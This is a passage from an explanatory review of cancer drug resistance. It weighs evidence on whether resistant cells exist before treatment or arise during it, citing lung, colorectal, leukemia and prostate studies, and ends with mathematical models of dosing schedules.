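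Another objection is that the cutoff between early and late colonies comes from a model rather than direct observation. The team's simulations indicated that resistant cells present before treatment would rarely take more than four weeks to form a visible colony. The main calculation assumes that resistant cells grow as fast as untreated ones, although the estimates changed little when the team varied the growth rate. If a colony becomes visible at about 1,000 cells, or ten doublings, a cell that doubles every two days would reach that size in 20 days, but one that doubles every week would need ten weeks. The test would attribute the slower colony to persisters, even if it grew from a cell that was resistant before treatment.

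The gap between the early and late colonies does not show whether the late ones came from pre-existing clones or from mutations that arose during treatment. If slow-growing clones had existed before treatment, some would probably have become visible between weeks 4 and 10. But colonies should also have appeared in those weeks if persisters mutate at a constant rate from the start and their resistant descendants grow at normal speed. Mutation during treatment could still explain the gap if the increase in mutation takes time to develop or if new mutants grow slowly at first.

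Relapsed tumors also often have few additional mutations. *Mutational signatures impact the evolution of anti-EGFR antibody resistance in colorectal cancer* (Woolston, Barber and colleagues, 2021) compared biopsies from 21 patients before cetuximab treatment and after their tumors progressed. The number of mutations did not increase, and there was only limited evidence that cetuximab had temporarily raised the mutation rate.

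The Turin team replies that the increase may be brief, affect few cells and be hidden by the growth of clones that were already resistant. This seems plausible from a rough calculation. If untreated cells divide every two days and acquire 0.6 mutations per division, a 7- to 50-fold increase in that rate over ten weeks would add about 150 to 1,050 mutations per cell. Only about 1% of the genome codes for protein, so sequencing that part would find between one and ten of them. A colorectal tumor with four mutations per million bases already has about 120 mutations in its protein-coding DNA.

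The total number of mutations is thus a poor test of a temporary increase in the mutation rate. In 2019 Russo and colleagues found almost no change in this total even after permanently disabling a mismatch-repair gene. They did find that microsatellites, short repeated sequences in which copying errors are common, had changed in length both in these cells and in drug-treated cells. But the reply also makes the hypothesis hard to refute with patients' biopsies, because it predicts little visible change in most of them.

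A larger study did find more mutations in patients who had already been treated. Boscolo Bielo, Napolitano and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic profiling of high tumor mutational load in microsatellite-stable colorectal cancer*, tested tumor DNA in the blood of 559 patients. The median was six mutations per million bases in the 354 who had already taken an EGFR antibody and four in the 205 who had not. The study cannot identify the cause of this difference, because the two groups were different patients and those who had taken the antibody had also received chemotherapy.

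### Thiopurine mutations in childhood leukemia

The two-step test used only cell lines, but mutations in patients can also show that a drug caused resistance. A single-base mutation can be any of six types, such as C to T, with four possible bases on each side. This gives 96 classes of mutation (6 × 4 × 4). Ultraviolet light, errors in DNA repair and some drugs each produce these classes in characteristic proportions, called a mutational signature.

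Li, Brady and colleagues (2019), in *Therapy-induced mutations drive the genomic landscape of relapsed acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, sequenced the genomes of healthy cells and leukemia cells from 103 children, with the leukemia cells taken at diagnosis and after relapse. They found two new mutational signatures, A and B, that appeared only after relapse. Signature A appeared in 14 relapses and signature B in 13, with two relapses having both. Neither signature appeared in 2,540 samples of other cancers and leukemias taken at diagnosis, or in 129 relapses of other cancers.

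Signature B probably came from thiopurines, a group of drugs that includes the 6-mercaptopurine Law gave to leukemic mice. Doctors used these drugs for childhood leukemia but rarely for the other cancers in the comparison. Cells can build thiopurines into their DNA in place of guanine, one of the four normal bases, which leads to copying errors.

To test this, Li and colleagues first exposed a leukemia cell line to rising doses of thiopurines for three months. Three-quarters of the mutations in the resistant clones appeared in more than one clone. New mutations should differ between clones, so this suggested that the drugs had selected related cells that were already resistant. The researchers then gave noncancerous breast cells a low dose of 6-thioguanine, another thiopurine, for seven weeks, and 97% of the mutations appeared in only one clone. After the researchers subtracted those that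 also arise without the drug, the rest closely matched signature B, with a similarity of 0.92 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions.

If thiopurines alone produce signature B, a mutation from that process must have occurred after the first thiopurine dose. The team did not detect resistance mutations in NT5C2 or PRPS1, two genes that affect thiopurines, in any diagnosis sample, even when they read the DNA more than 50,000 times. Such a test can still miss rare mutant cells, whereas the signature is positive evidence that a mutation arose after diagnosis and also identifies its cause.

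The number of signature B mutations increased with the time from diagnosis to relapse, by about 0.77 per day. Two signatures associated with normal aging added only 0.17 and 0.11 per day. In one child who relapsed three times, signature B accounted for no mutations at diagnosis, 945 at the second relapse and 1,447 at the third.

The signature gives only a probability that treatment caused a particular mutation. Suppose thiopurines caused 300 mutations in a leukemia, 20% of them in the same class as the resistance mutation, and other processes caused 1,000, 3% of them in that class. We would then expect 60 mutations of this class from thiopurines and 30 from other processes, so the probability that thiopurines caused the resistance mutation is two in three.

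Li and colleagues examined 39 mutations that appeared at relapse in four genes linked to drug resistance. For 18 of them (46%), signature A or B was the most likely cause. Twelve had a better than even chance of coming from thiopurines. Some of these made cells resistant to other drugs, including three mutations in NR3C1, the gene for the receptor that steroid drugs act on. The source of signature A is unknown but is probably a drug given early in treatment, because the number of signature A mutations did not rise with time.

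Most NT5C2 mutations other than the most common one occurred in leukemias without signature B, so cells can also become resistant through other mutations. Some children whose leukemia had a thiopurine mutation might have relapsed without it, so these figures do not mean that thiopurines caused 46% of relapses.

### When the leukemia returned

The timing of relapse suggests that some leukemias contained resistant cells at diagnosis. From repeated measurements in 19 patients, Li and colleagues estimated that resistant cells double about every 5.3 days. Their model predicts that, if a single resistant cell exists at diagnosis, 95% of patients will relapse within 213 days if resistant cells double every five days, or within 374 days if they double every nine. Between 75% and 100% of relapses in the first nine months fit this range.

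The team also compared mutations in 12 genes linked to drug response. New mutations in these genes appeared in 17% of relapses before nine months, 65% of those between 9 and 36 months, and 32% of later ones. The team suggests that many relapses in the middle period began with a persister that survived the first treatment and later acquired a resistance mutation. But a slow-growing resistant clone already present at diagnosis could also return at that time.

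No relapse in the first nine months had either new signature. For signature B, this may be partly because thiopurine treatment began three to four months after diagnosis, which left the drugs little time to act. A child who relapsed at six months would have accumulated only about 45 to 70 thiopurine mutations, fewer than the 79 that were the smallest number the team detected in any relapse.

Studies of other leukemias give mixed results. *The genomic landscape of relapsed infant and childhood KMT2A-rearranged acute leukemia* (2025) found that chemotherapy was the main source of mutations in 9 of 14 relapsed lymphoblastic leukemias with a rearranged KMT2A gene. This was true of 89% of early relapses but only 20% of very early ones. *The evolution of relapse of adult T cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia* (2020) found no drug signature in adults with the T cell form of the disease.

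The drugs may have caused mutations despite such a negative result. Each surviving cell acquires its own set of mutations, and ordinary sequencing detects them only if that cell's descendants make up a large part of the relapsed tumor. If thousands of cells survive and regrow together, each mutation may remain too rare to find.

A drug signature can also reveal resistance that an earlier treatment caused. In colorectal cancer, Woolston and colleagues found that SBS17b, a chemotherapy signature, was the main source of certain KRAS, NRAS and EGFR mutations that become more common when tumors resist EGFR antibodies. Patients progressed sooner on cetuximab and were more likely to develop these mutations if their tumors already had the signature before they started the drug. If the mutations date from the earlier chemotherapy, the resistance is pre-existing with respect to cetuximab, even though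 the chemotherapy caused it.

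## When both routes operate in one tumor

One tumor can contain cells that were resistant before the first dose and others that become resistant during treatment. The 2017 reanalysis of Luria and Delbrück's counts could not exclude such a mixture in bacteria, and several experiments have since found one in cancer cells.

### Early and late T790M in one lung cancer line

In *Tumor cells can follow distinct evolutionary paths to become resistant*, Hata, Niederst and colleagues (2016) worked with PC9, a lung cancer line with mutated EGFR. They had earlier grown two PC9 cultures in gefitinib until both became resistant through the T790M mutation, which took 6 weeks in one culture and 24 in the other. To find out why the times differed, they put 5,000 untreated cells into each of 1,260 wells and added gefitinib.

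After two weeks, 90 wells had a fast-growing resistant colony, while the others had only a few tolerant cells. All 50 of the early colonies tested had T790M. Two other treatments showed that these colonies did not grow out of the tolerant cells. WZ4002, an EGFR inhibitor that also works against T790M, prevented the early colonies but left tolerant cells alive. Gefitinib combined with a drug that blocks another growth-signal receptor, IGF-1R, eliminated the tolerant cells, but the early colonies still appeared.

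Barcodes indicated that the early colonies came from cells that were already resistant. The team split barcoded PC9 cells into five cultures of 20 million each and treated them with gefitinib. About 90% of the barcodes enriched in one culture were also enriched in at least two others, and more than half were enriched in all five. Two more barcoded populations gave the same result.

Hata and colleagues estimated from the number of early colonies that one untreated cell in 25,000 to 50,000 had T790M. PC9 cells have 8 to 10 copies of the EGFR gene, and one mutant copy is enough for resistance. Therefore, only about one gene copy in 200,000 to 500,000 was mutant, too few for the usual tests to detect.

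The team continued gefitinib in 16 wells that had only tolerant cells. After 12 to 16 weeks, the cells had multiplied enough to test and were partly resistant, with no detectable T790M. By the time the cultures were fully resistant, five of the 16 had acquired T790M. In three late cultures that the team followed more closely, the mutation first appeared in a minority of cells after 34, 43 and 47 weeks, then took over within about a month. Some cultures without T790M had mutations in other growth-signaling genes, such as KRAS and BRAF.

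The team grew ten sublines from single PC9 cells to check that the late mutants had not been present from the start. None of the sublines produced early colonies, but 8 of 14 cultures from one subline acquired T790M within 40 weeks. Mutations that arose while the subline was multiplying before treatment are unlikely to explain these eight cultures. At the mutation rate the team assumed, growing one cell into ten million would leave an average of about three T790M cells per million. The 14 cultures started with 70,000 cells in total, so they should have included about 0.2 such cells.

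Hata and colleagues also added single labeled T790M cells to cultures of the sublines. Of the labeled colonies that appeared within ten weeks, 73% appeared in the first two weeks. From this, they calculated a 0.6% probability that undetected T790M cells could explain the late mutants in four sublines. But the labeled cells came from an early colony, so they were known to grow fast in gefitinib, and slower mutants might have taken longer to appear. The speed of the late takeovers is better evidence, because a clone that can take over a culture in a month would probably not have gone undetected for 34 weeks.

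### Whether gefitinib caused the late mutations

The late mutations were new, but this does not make them therapy-induced. Hata and colleagues calculated how often T790M should arise by chance among tolerant cells. If a culture starts with N0 tolerant cells that divide at rate b and die at rate d, the number of divisions by time T is approximately

N0 · e^((b − d)T) · b/(b − d).

By one estimate, a culture started with 150 tolerant cells, each dividing about 0.39 times a day and dying at a rate of 0.36 a day. The cells divided fairly often, but their number grew slowly because deaths nearly offset divisions. The estimated total over 16 weeks is about 51,000 divisions.

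The team estimated the mutation rate for T790M by multiplying an average rate of 7 × 10^−10 per base per division by 360, because T790M involves a type of base change that is 18 times as common as the average, EGFR mutates about twice as fast as other genes, and PC9 has about ten copies of it. This gives 2.5 × 10^−7 per division. With 51,000 divisions, about 1.3% of cultures should acquire T790M within 16 weeks, and the team observed 1.5%.

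An ordinary mutation rate can thus account for the late mutants, which would then be neither pre-existing nor therapy-induced. In the colorectal cancer lines, by contrast, persisters mutated 7 to 50 times as fast as untreated cells. However, the agreement between 1.3% and 1.5% does not rule out an increase in PC9's mutation rate. Hata and colleagues note that published estimates of the basic mutation rate range from 10^−11 to 10^−7, so a lower basic rate that rose under gefitinib would fit equally well.

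Early and late colonies had the same mutation, but late clones in general died less readily when treated with WZ4002, and the late T790M cells in the 24-week culture still resembled tolerant cells in their gene activity. Four of seven T790M lines grown from patients' tumors also died less readily, and these came from the patients whose first EGFR inhibitor had worked longest. This fits a late origin in persisters, but seven patients are too few to establish it. *Drug-tolerant persister cells in cancer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still describes the clinical relevance of persisters as poorly understood.

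### Inferring the route from barcodes and cell counts

Hata and colleagues knew which mutation to look for, but for many drugs nobody does. In those cases, a mathematical model can estimate how much pre-existing and therapy-induced resistance each contribute without identifying the resistant cells.

*Acquired resistance to combined BET and CDK4/6 inhibition in triple-negative breast cancer* describes a simple model with two unknowns: the share of barcodes that are resistant before treatment, ρ, and the chance that a dividing sensitive cell produces a resistant daughter, μ. The researchers measured the growth rates of sensitive and resistant cells, then simulated 18 passages of replicate cultures for many combinations of ρ and μ. They compared each simulation with the real cultures by the diversity of the surviving barcodes and the proportion of them shared between replicates. The results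 were consistent with resistance acquired during the experiment.

Cell counts add information about timing. Suppose treatment kills nearly all of a million cells within a few days, and resistant cells double every three days. If 1,000 cells were resistant at the start, they will restore the population in every replicate after ten doublings, or about 30 days. Suppose instead that only tolerant cells survive, and one becomes fully resistant on day 20 in one culture and on day 50 in another. Each mutant needs 20 doublings, or about 60 days, to reach a million, so the cultures recover around days 80 and 110, usually with different barcodes.

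*Quantitative measurement of phenotype dynamics during cancer drug resistance evolution* (2025) combines both kinds of data in one framework. The framework accurately recovered how resistance had developed in simulated populations. The researchers then used it on two colorectal cancer cell lines that they exposed to the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil (5-FU) until resistance evolved.

In SW620, the framework indicated a stable group of cells that were resistant before treatment. In HCT116, cells switched into a slow-growing resistant state, and some later progressed at random to full resistance. Single-cell RNA and DNA sequencing supported both conclusions. Resistance to the same drug can therefore arise by different routes in two cell lines from the same type of cancer. The Institute of Cancer Research in London, where part of the team works, reports that the researchers have turned the method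 into a tool for drug development.

This kind of inference can only choose among histories that the model allows. If cells become resistant in ten small steps, a model with one sensitive and one resistant state will still produce a best estimate of ρ and μ. Piras, Galvagno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference of lineage hierarchies, growth, and drug response mechanisms in cancer* that barcodes often show only a clone's average behavior and miss changes in individual cells. Cell counts do not remove this limit.

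Both routes may even contribute to resistance in the same culture. *Identification of collateral sensitivity and evolutionary landscape of chemotherapy-induced drug resistance* tracked its most capecitabine-resistant colorectal culture by sequencing barcodes that dying cells had released into the medium. Over six months, the culture showed increases in 47 barcodes classed as pre-existing and 33 classed as new. As before, the 33 are only possible cases of new resistance.

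### Resistance that builds up in steps

In PC9, a single mutation made a cell resistant, so the team could try to date that event in each colony. The lung cancer cells that Vander Velde and colleagues treated with ALK inhibitors became resistant gradually, with no single event to date. The simulations that fit best had between 3 and 100 steps, and those with a single step fit worst at every mutation rate.

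The team also tested whether known resistance mechanisms were enough to explain the resistance. Most cells that had become resistant to the ALK inhibitor crizotinib had extra copies of the abnormal ALK gene. But when the researchers made untreated cells produce similar amounts of the ALK protein, resistance increased only slightly. Cells with high levels of both ALK and HER2, another growth-signal receptor, were more resistant than cells with only one of these changes, but still less resistant than the cells that had evolved under treatment.

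Some of the changes seem to have begun as a direct response to the drug. HER2 activity rose within 48 hours of exposure to either crizotinib or alectinib, another ALK inhibitor. With longer treatment, it fell under crizotinib but stayed high under alectinib. Alectinib-resistant cells, but not crizotinib-resistant ones, also had new chemical marks of gene activation near the HER2 gene. A temporary response may therefore have become heritable where it helped cells survive.

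*Epigenetic heritability of cell plasticity drives cancer drug resistance* reports a mix of selection and change in organoids, small three-dimensional cultures grown from colorectal cancer patients' cells. Different targeted drugs selected different subclones. The cells inherited an epigenetic state that allowed several patterns of gene activity, so clones could expand while their individual cells continued to change. As with the predisposed melanoma cells, neither "pre-existing" nor "therapy-induced" describes the whole process, but one can still ask when and why each change occurred.

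### How the timing of treatment changed the route in mice

Most prostate cancers need androgens, the male sex hormones, to grow. Treatment lowers androgen levels and blocks the androgen receptor with drugs such as enzalutamide. In *Timing of treatment shapes the path to androgen receptor signaling inhibitor resistance*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) barcoded human prostate cancer cells and injected them into mice. They castrated some mice beforehand and gave them enzalutamide from the day of injection, to imitate treatment when few cancer cells remain. In other mice, they let tumors grow to about 200 cubic millimeters before starting the same treatment.

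With early treatment, the same two clones dominated the resistant tumors. They had each made up about 2% of the injected cells but averaged 33% and 24% of the tumors that grew. When treatment began later, the tumors responded and then regrew, but these two clones averaged less than 0.001% each. The regrown tumors consisted mainly of clones that also did well in untreated mice. Lee and colleagues concluded that many drug-sensitive clones had adapted, even though resistant clones were present.

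The resistant clones had a disadvantage before treatment, which may partly explain the difference. In untreated mice, their share fell to about 0.5%, and adding an androgen to cell cultures also reduced it. By the time an established tumor received treatment, it had relatively few of these cells.

The resistant clones still seem to have mattered. When the team injected the most successful sensitive clone alone, its tumors did not become resistant, but resistance developed when they injected it together with one of the resistant clones. In a mixture of six clones that included both, the sensitive clone made up most of the regrown tumor. A small resistant clone may therefore help sensitive cells adapt, in some unknown way, even though few cells in the relapsed tumor descend from it. If so, pre-existing resistance could be necessary for relapse in both settings, as one of the journal's reviewers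 pointed out.

The same reviewer asked whether the two clones had come to dominate under early treatment only because they were common at the start. Lee and coauthors replied that these were the second and third most common clones, and that the most common one had not come to dominate. They also agreed that their early-treatment model does not exactly reproduce residual disease in patients, whose remaining cells have usually spread from an existing tumor. In a second cell line, early treatment prevented visible tumors for more than five months, and tumors appeared only after the team stopped enzalutamide. This result shows that some clones survived better than others, but not that they could grow during treatment.

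The evidence that sensitive clones adapted is also incomplete, because the barcodes identify which clones survived but not whether most of a clone's cells adapted or only a few resistant members regrew. A tumor of 200 cubic millimeters has roughly 200 million cells, so a clone that makes up 1% of it has two million. If one of those cells became resistant before treatment and its descendants regrew, they would have the same barcode as the sensitive cells.

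### How population size affects which route causes relapse

When resistance requires a rare mutation, the number of cells helps determine which route causes relapse. Suppose that each ordinary cell divides once a day, with a chance u of one in a hundred million of becoming resistant at each division. During treatment, 1% of the cells survive as persisters for 70 days, and each has 20 times the ordinary chance per day. For simplicity, no mutant clone dies out. A tumor of N cells has then had an average of uN mutations before treatment, and during treatment its persisters acquire

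0.01N × 70 × 20u = 14uN.

The last column of the table counts a tumor as relapsing if it has at least one mutant from either period.

| Cells at the first dose | Chance of a pre-existing mutant | Chance of a new mutant during treatment | Share of relapsing tumors with no pre-existing mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 93% |
| 10^6 | 1% | 13% | 93% |
| 10^7 | 10% | 75% | 88% |
| 10^8 | 63% | practically 100% | 37% |
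| 10^9 | practically 100% | practically 100% | under 0.01% |

New mutations outnumber pre-existing ones by 14 to 1 at every tumor size, yet in a tumor of a billion cells they hardly affect the relapse. Such a tumor has about 200 resistant cells on average at the first dose, and usually at least a few dozen. Its ten million persisters produce about two new mutants a day. If all resistant cells double daily, a mutant that arises on day 5 leaves 1/32 as many descendants as one present on day 0. Together, the new mutants contribute about as much to the regrown tumor as three extra resistant cells on day 0 would.

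Waiting time matters more in a tumor of ten million cells, because the persisters produce only one new mutant every 50 days on average. A pre-existing mutant would have a long head start, but nine in ten tumors of this size do not contain one. In those tumors, relapse depends on how long the persisters survive. If they last 14 days instead of 70, the chance that they produce a new mutant falls from 75% to 24%.

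Small wells and a large tumor can therefore suggest different origins of resistance even if their cells behave identically. Ten thousand wells with 20,000 cells each contain 200 million cells. On average, two wells would have a pre-existing mutant and 28 would gain a new one. Each clone would grow without competition from the others, so an experimenter would conclude that most resistance arises during treatment. A single tumor of 200 million cells would have the same average numbers of mutations, but it would also have an 86% chance of containing at least one pre-existing mutant, whose descendants can take over before most of the new mutants arise.

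Chance can also produce different answers when the same team repeats an experiment. For *Single-cell lineage analysis reveals genetic and epigenetic interplay in glioblastoma drug resistance* (2020), Eyler, Matsunaga and colleagues barcoded cells from a glioblastoma, a brain tumor, and treated them with dasatinib. In the first experiment, a single family came to dominate in three of the four cultures, a different one in each. In the second, the same family took over all six cultures, growing from less than 0.014% of the cells at the start to 52–89% after 56 days.

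The cells of this family had extra copies of IRS2, a gene involved in growth signals. Two of the winning families in the first experiment had extra copies of a related gene, IRS1. The IRS2 change probably occurred well before the team divided the cells among the cultures, while the IRS1 changes probably occurred after the division or shortly before it. In both experiments, many other families survived as persisters, and those the team tested lost their tolerance when grown without dasatinib.

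Population size has a different effect when resistance does not require a rare mutation. If one cell in a hundred can adapt to the drug, even a tumor of 10,000 cells has about a hundred such cells. A larger tumor is more likely to contain a pre-existing mutant, but that mutant must compete with far more adapting cells. This may be why sensitive clones regrew in the established prostate tumors, although a calculation based only on rare mutations would have favored the resistant ones.

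## How the origin of resistance changes the choice of treatment

In Hata and colleagues' experiments on PC9 lung cancer cells, one treatment stopped the cells that were already resistant and a different one killed the tolerant cells. The origin of resistance also affects the choice of dose and timing. More of the same drug will not remove resistant cells that existed before treatment. But if the drug helps to create resistant cells, its dose and duration contribute to resistance, and less of it may work better.

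### When resistant cells are already there

The practice of giving the highest dose a patient can tolerate goes back to experiments on leukemic mice in the 1960s, which Strobl and colleagues describe. Howard Skipper's team found that a single high dose was more likely to cure a mouse than low daily doses, even though the daily doses added up to more drug. Most of the leukemia cells were dividing and sensitive to the drug, so killing as many as possible at once gave the best chance of a cure.

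This reasoning does not apply to cells that fully resist the drug. Killing them requires a second drug, preferably from the start, because each time a cell that resists the first drug divides, it can produce one that resists both, as in the Goldie–Coldman model.

If no second drug exists, a high dose of the first can do harm, depending on how strongly the cells compete. *Conditional Success of Adaptive Therapy* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which all the tumor's cells share limited space and nutrients. In the model's simplest form, resistant cells in a tumor at 75% of its maximum size grow at about a quarter of their full speed, so killing the sensitive cells around them could make them grow four times as fast. In a tumor at 10% of its maximum size, resistant cells already grow at 90% of full speed, so sensitive cells hardly hold them back.

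Adaptive therapy is meant to preserve the competition between sensitive and resistant cells. Doctors typically stop the drug when the tumor has shrunk to half its original size and resume when it has regrown to its original size. Sun and colleagues compared this approach with continuous treatment at the maximum dose and varied the size at which treatment stopped. Adaptive therapy worked better for some tumors at every stopping size and for others only at certain sizes. It typically worked worse at every stopping size for tumors that were small at the start. Sensitive cells add to the tumor's size, so sparing them is useful only if they slow the growth of resistant cells enough to make up for it.

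Breaks from the drug can help even if all the resistance existed before treatment, so if a patient does better with breaks, that is not evidence that the drug induced the resistance.

### Separate terms for chance and induction

The model by Greene and colleagues can compare a drug that only selects resistant cells with one that also creates them. S and R are the numbers of sensitive and resistant cells, and u is the dose:

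dS/dt = r(1 − (S + R)/K)S − (ε + αu)S − d·u·S + γR

dR/dt = r_R(1 − (S + R)/K)R + (ε + αu)S − d_R·u·R − γR

Sensitive cells grow at rate r, slowing as the tumor approaches its maximum size K. As before, they become resistant by chance at rate ε and because of the drug at rate αu. The drug kills sensitive cells at rate d·u. Resistant cells grow more slowly, at rate r_R. The drug kills them at rate d_R·u, and they become sensitive again at rate γ. In their main analysis, Greene and colleagues set d_R and γ to zero, which makes resistance complete and permanent. Every schedule then ends with a fully resistant tumor, so treatment can only delay its growth.

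They compared two drugs that kill sensitive cells equally well but differ in α. One schedule gave a constant dose, and the other gave the same dose in pulses separated by fixed breaks. The table shows how long the tumor took to reach the size that counted as failure. One time unit is about 1.4 times as long as sensitive cells take to double when space is unlimited.

| Induction term α | Constant dose | Pulsed dose |
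|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 90 | about 14 |
| 0.01 | about 45 | about 61 |

When the drug did not induce resistance, pulsed treatment failed early because sensitive cells regrew during the breaks. The tumor was still almost entirely sensitive when treatment failed. The constant dose also did better when both schedules delivered the same total amount of drug.

With induction, both tumors were mostly resistant by the end. The breaks helped because the drug had less time to make cells resistant and because the surviving sensitive cells competed with the resistant ones. The pulsed schedule also used about a third as much drug.

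Greene and colleagues do not claim that this ranking holds for all parameter values. They also cite a 2015 lung cancer model by Liu and colleagues that produced a different result. In that model, a continuous low dose with high-dose pulses was best whether the mutation rate rose, fell or stayed the same as the dose increased.

In *Mathematical Details on a Cancer Resistance Model*, Greene, Sanchez-Tapia and Sontag (2020) let the dose vary freely up to a maximum and calculated which schedule delays failure longest. In one example, the schedule began with the maximum dose, followed by a break, then a dose just high enough to hold the tumor at the largest acceptable size, and finally the maximum dose again. The tumor spent most of the time at 90% of its maximum possible size. A patient might prefer a smaller tumor for a shorter time, but the calculation maximizes only the delay.

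Some results also depend on the assumption that resistant cells grow at a fifth of the rate of sensitive ones. For an effective drug, raising α from 0.001 to 0.1 shortened the longest possible delay from 281 to 82 time units. For a drug that killed very few cells, the same increase lengthened the delay from 6.9 to 15.8, because the drug mainly helped by turning fast-growing cells into slow-growing ones.

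### Measuring induction

Greene and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether a drug induces resistance, using cell lines that differ in their sensitivity to the drug (d). The experimenter treats cultures of each line with a range of constant doses, records how long each culture takes to reach a set size, and notes the longest time for each line. This time should be the same for every line if the drug does not induce resistance (α = 0), and longer for the more sensitive lines if it does (α > 0).

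In the equations without induction, the dose matters only through d·u, the product of the cell line's sensitivity and the dose, so treatment works equally well on a line that is half as sensitive if the dose is doubled. If the drug also induces resistance, doubling the dose doubles the rate at which it makes cells resistant. Treatment therefore cannot work as well on the less sensitive line at any dose.

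The lines would have to be alike in growth rate and everything else except sensitivity. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that such lines may be hard to make and suggest treating the work as a thought experiment.

In principle, one can also calculate α from the total number of cells, as Greene and colleagues showed in their 2020 paper. If all the cells are sensitive at the start, the first effect of a dose on their number gives d. Apart from growth, the number of sensitive cells then falls at the rate (d + α)u, because some die and others become resistant. The killing slows at the same rate, which gives d + α, and subtracting d leaves α. The proof assumes perfect measurements. At the paper's standard values, d = 1 and α = 0.01, d and d + α differ by only 1%, so a small error in either would hide the induction.

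### When the drug raises the mutation rate

Pulsed treatment in the Greene model postpones an inevitable failure. Kuosmanen, Cairns and colleagues (2021), in *Drug-induced resistance evolution necessitates less aggressive treatment*, instead looked for the dose most likely to cure a tumor that has no resistant cells at the start. The expected number of mutants that found lasting clones is

n = π ∫ S(t)μ(u) dt,

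where μ(u) is the mutation rate at dose u and π is the chance that a mutant's clone survives. The chance of cure is e^(−n).

A higher dose reduces the number of sensitive cells faster but may raise the mutation rate. Suppose that sensitive cells decline at a rate of 0.5 per day at one dose and 0.6 at twice that dose, because the killing effect levels off. If the mutation rate is the same at both doses, the higher dose leads to 17% fewer mutants. If the mutation rate is twice normal at the lower dose and three times normal at the higher one, the higher dose leads to 25% more mutants.

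Kuosmanen and colleagues simulated 2,000 treatments at each dose, with a drug that raised the mutation rate less than tenfold. Cure was most likely at about a tenth of the dose at which the killing effect leveled off. The full dose produced almost five times as many lasting mutants. When treatment failed, the regrown tumor was smallest at an even lower dose, because the mutants tended to arise later.

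They suggest using this pattern to test for drug-induced resistance without measuring the mutation rate. If treatment succeeds most often at an intermediate dose, the drug may be inducing resistance.

The advice to lower the dose applies only to tumors that the drug has a reasonable chance of curing. If resistant cells are already present or almost certain to arise, a lower dose will not prevent relapse. The advice also applies only if the mutation rate rises with the dose. The 7- to 50-fold increase in the mutation rate of colorectal persisters would not by itself justify a lower dose if a small dose caused the same increase as a large one. In that case, blocking the mechanism behind the increase would make more sense. The REV1 inhibitor may have done this in the same cell lines.

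### When the drug makes cells tolerant

A drug can increase the number of tolerant cells by making sensitive cells switch to tolerance more often or by preventing tolerant cells from switching back. Gunnarsson, Magnússon and Foo (2024), in *Optimal dosing of anti-cancer treatment under drug-induced plasticity*, give the example of tolerance caused by methyl marks on DNA. A drug that boosts the enzymes that add new marks makes more cells become tolerant, while a drug that boosts the enzyme that copies existing marks during cell division keeps cells tolerant for longer.

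The best dose then depends on how dose affects the rate of switching. In the Turin team's experiments, WiDr cells switched to tolerance faster as the dose rose, while DiFi cells switched at about the same rate at any dose. For WiDr, Gunnarsson and colleagues calculated that the best treatment is a constant low dose, at 85% of the dose that has half the maximum effect on sensitive cells. Over ten simulated days, this treatment shrank the population about as much as a rising schedule that used five times as much drug. For DiFi, they recommend the maximum dose without breaks, because a lower dose would kill fewer cells without reducing switching. Both lines have therapy-induced tolerance, so knowing the origin is not enough to choose the dose.

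These two lines are extreme cases. Gunnarsson (2026) examined the range between them in *Sharp transitions between optimal therapy regimes reveal robust dosing strategies*. In the model, cells are either sensitive or tolerant, the drug kills only sensitive cells, and tolerant cells never become permanently resistant. Killing, switching to tolerance and switching back each have their own half-effective dose. The best schedule gives the slowest long-run tumor growth, calculated as if breaks in treatment were very short and frequent.

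| Effect of the drug on switching | Effect occurs at doses too low to kill well | Effect requires higher doses than killing |
|---|---|---|
| More cells become tolerant | Maximum dose, continuous | Low dose, continuous |
| Fewer tolerant cells switch back | Maximum dose with breaks | Low dose, continuous |
| Both | Maximum dose with breaks | Low dose, continuous |

Breaks in treatment help only if the drug prevents tolerant cells from becoming sensitive again. If even a small dose prevents this, lowering the dose does not help, but stopping the drug lets the cells become sensitive, and the next dose kills them. If only a high dose prevents it, a constant low dose can kill sensitive cells while letting tolerant ones become sensitive again.

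For a drug that kills cells and affects switching back to sensitivity but not switching to resistance, the best schedule changes abruptly where the half-effective doses for killing and for switching back are equal. At that point, many schedules work equally well. For example, if it is best to give a very high dose half the time, then it is just as good to give twice the half-effective dose three-quarters of the time, or the half-effective dose without breaks. If the two half-effective doses differ slightly, the best schedule is at one end of this range.

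When the drug makes cells switch to a tolerant state more often but doesn't affect how often they switch back, the dose hardly affects long-run growth. A low dose can still delay the tumor's return to its original size, because fewer cells become tolerant at the beginning. If the drug has little effect on switching in either direction, a continuous maximum dose is best throughout.

### How robust the advice is

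Doctors do not know these half-effective doses for their patients, so Gunnarsson simulated patients whose drug effects varied widely and looked for the single schedule that worked best on average. The table compares this schedule with the continuous maximum dose.

| Knowledge about the drug | Best single schedule | Patients who do better | Their average reduction in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
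| Only the wide ranges | 6.2 times the half-effective dose, 82% of the time | 70% | 6% |
| It can at least halve the rate of switching back | 6.6 times, 64% of the time | 96% | 17% |
| Both effects on switching require higher doses than killing | 1.9 times, continuous | 87% | 9% |
| It can at least halve the rate of switching back, and both effects require higher doses than killing | 1.4 times, continuous | 99.9% | 26% |

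When almost nothing is known about the drug, the best single schedule does little harm but brings little benefit. In the 30% of patients who do worse, the tumor grows 2% faster on average and at most 9% faster. If the tumor would otherwise double every 29 days, a 6% reduction in growth rate lengthens the doubling time by about two days. The schedule's clearer advantage is that it uses much less drug.

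Even perfect knowledge could not improve the results much in this simulation, because no schedule can reduce long-run growth by more than 40%. Gunnarsson based the growth rates on experiments with PC9 cells. Tolerant cells grow by 0.1% an hour, and without the drug 0.04% switch back each hour. Even if all of those died, the tolerant population would still grow by 0.06% an hour. With other rates, the best schedule eradicated a tumor that eventually regrew under the maximum dose. The simulated patients differed only in the drug's effects on switching, so the results do not show whether the advice holds for tumors with other growth rates.

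A schedule that slows the growth of tolerant cells may also fail if these persisters can become permanently resistant, as they did in several of the cell lines. It might leave more of them alive for longer, with more chances to mutate. Gunnarsson plans to add permanent resistance to the model.

The 2024 model also leaves out side effects and the time a drug takes to enter and leave the body, which matter most for schedules with breaks. In *Evolution of Resistance to Targeted Anti-Cancer Therapies*, Foo and Michor (2009) included toxicity limits when they compared continuous and pulsed treatment, but they modeled resistance that arises through a single genetic or epigenetic change.

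### Treatment breaks in patients

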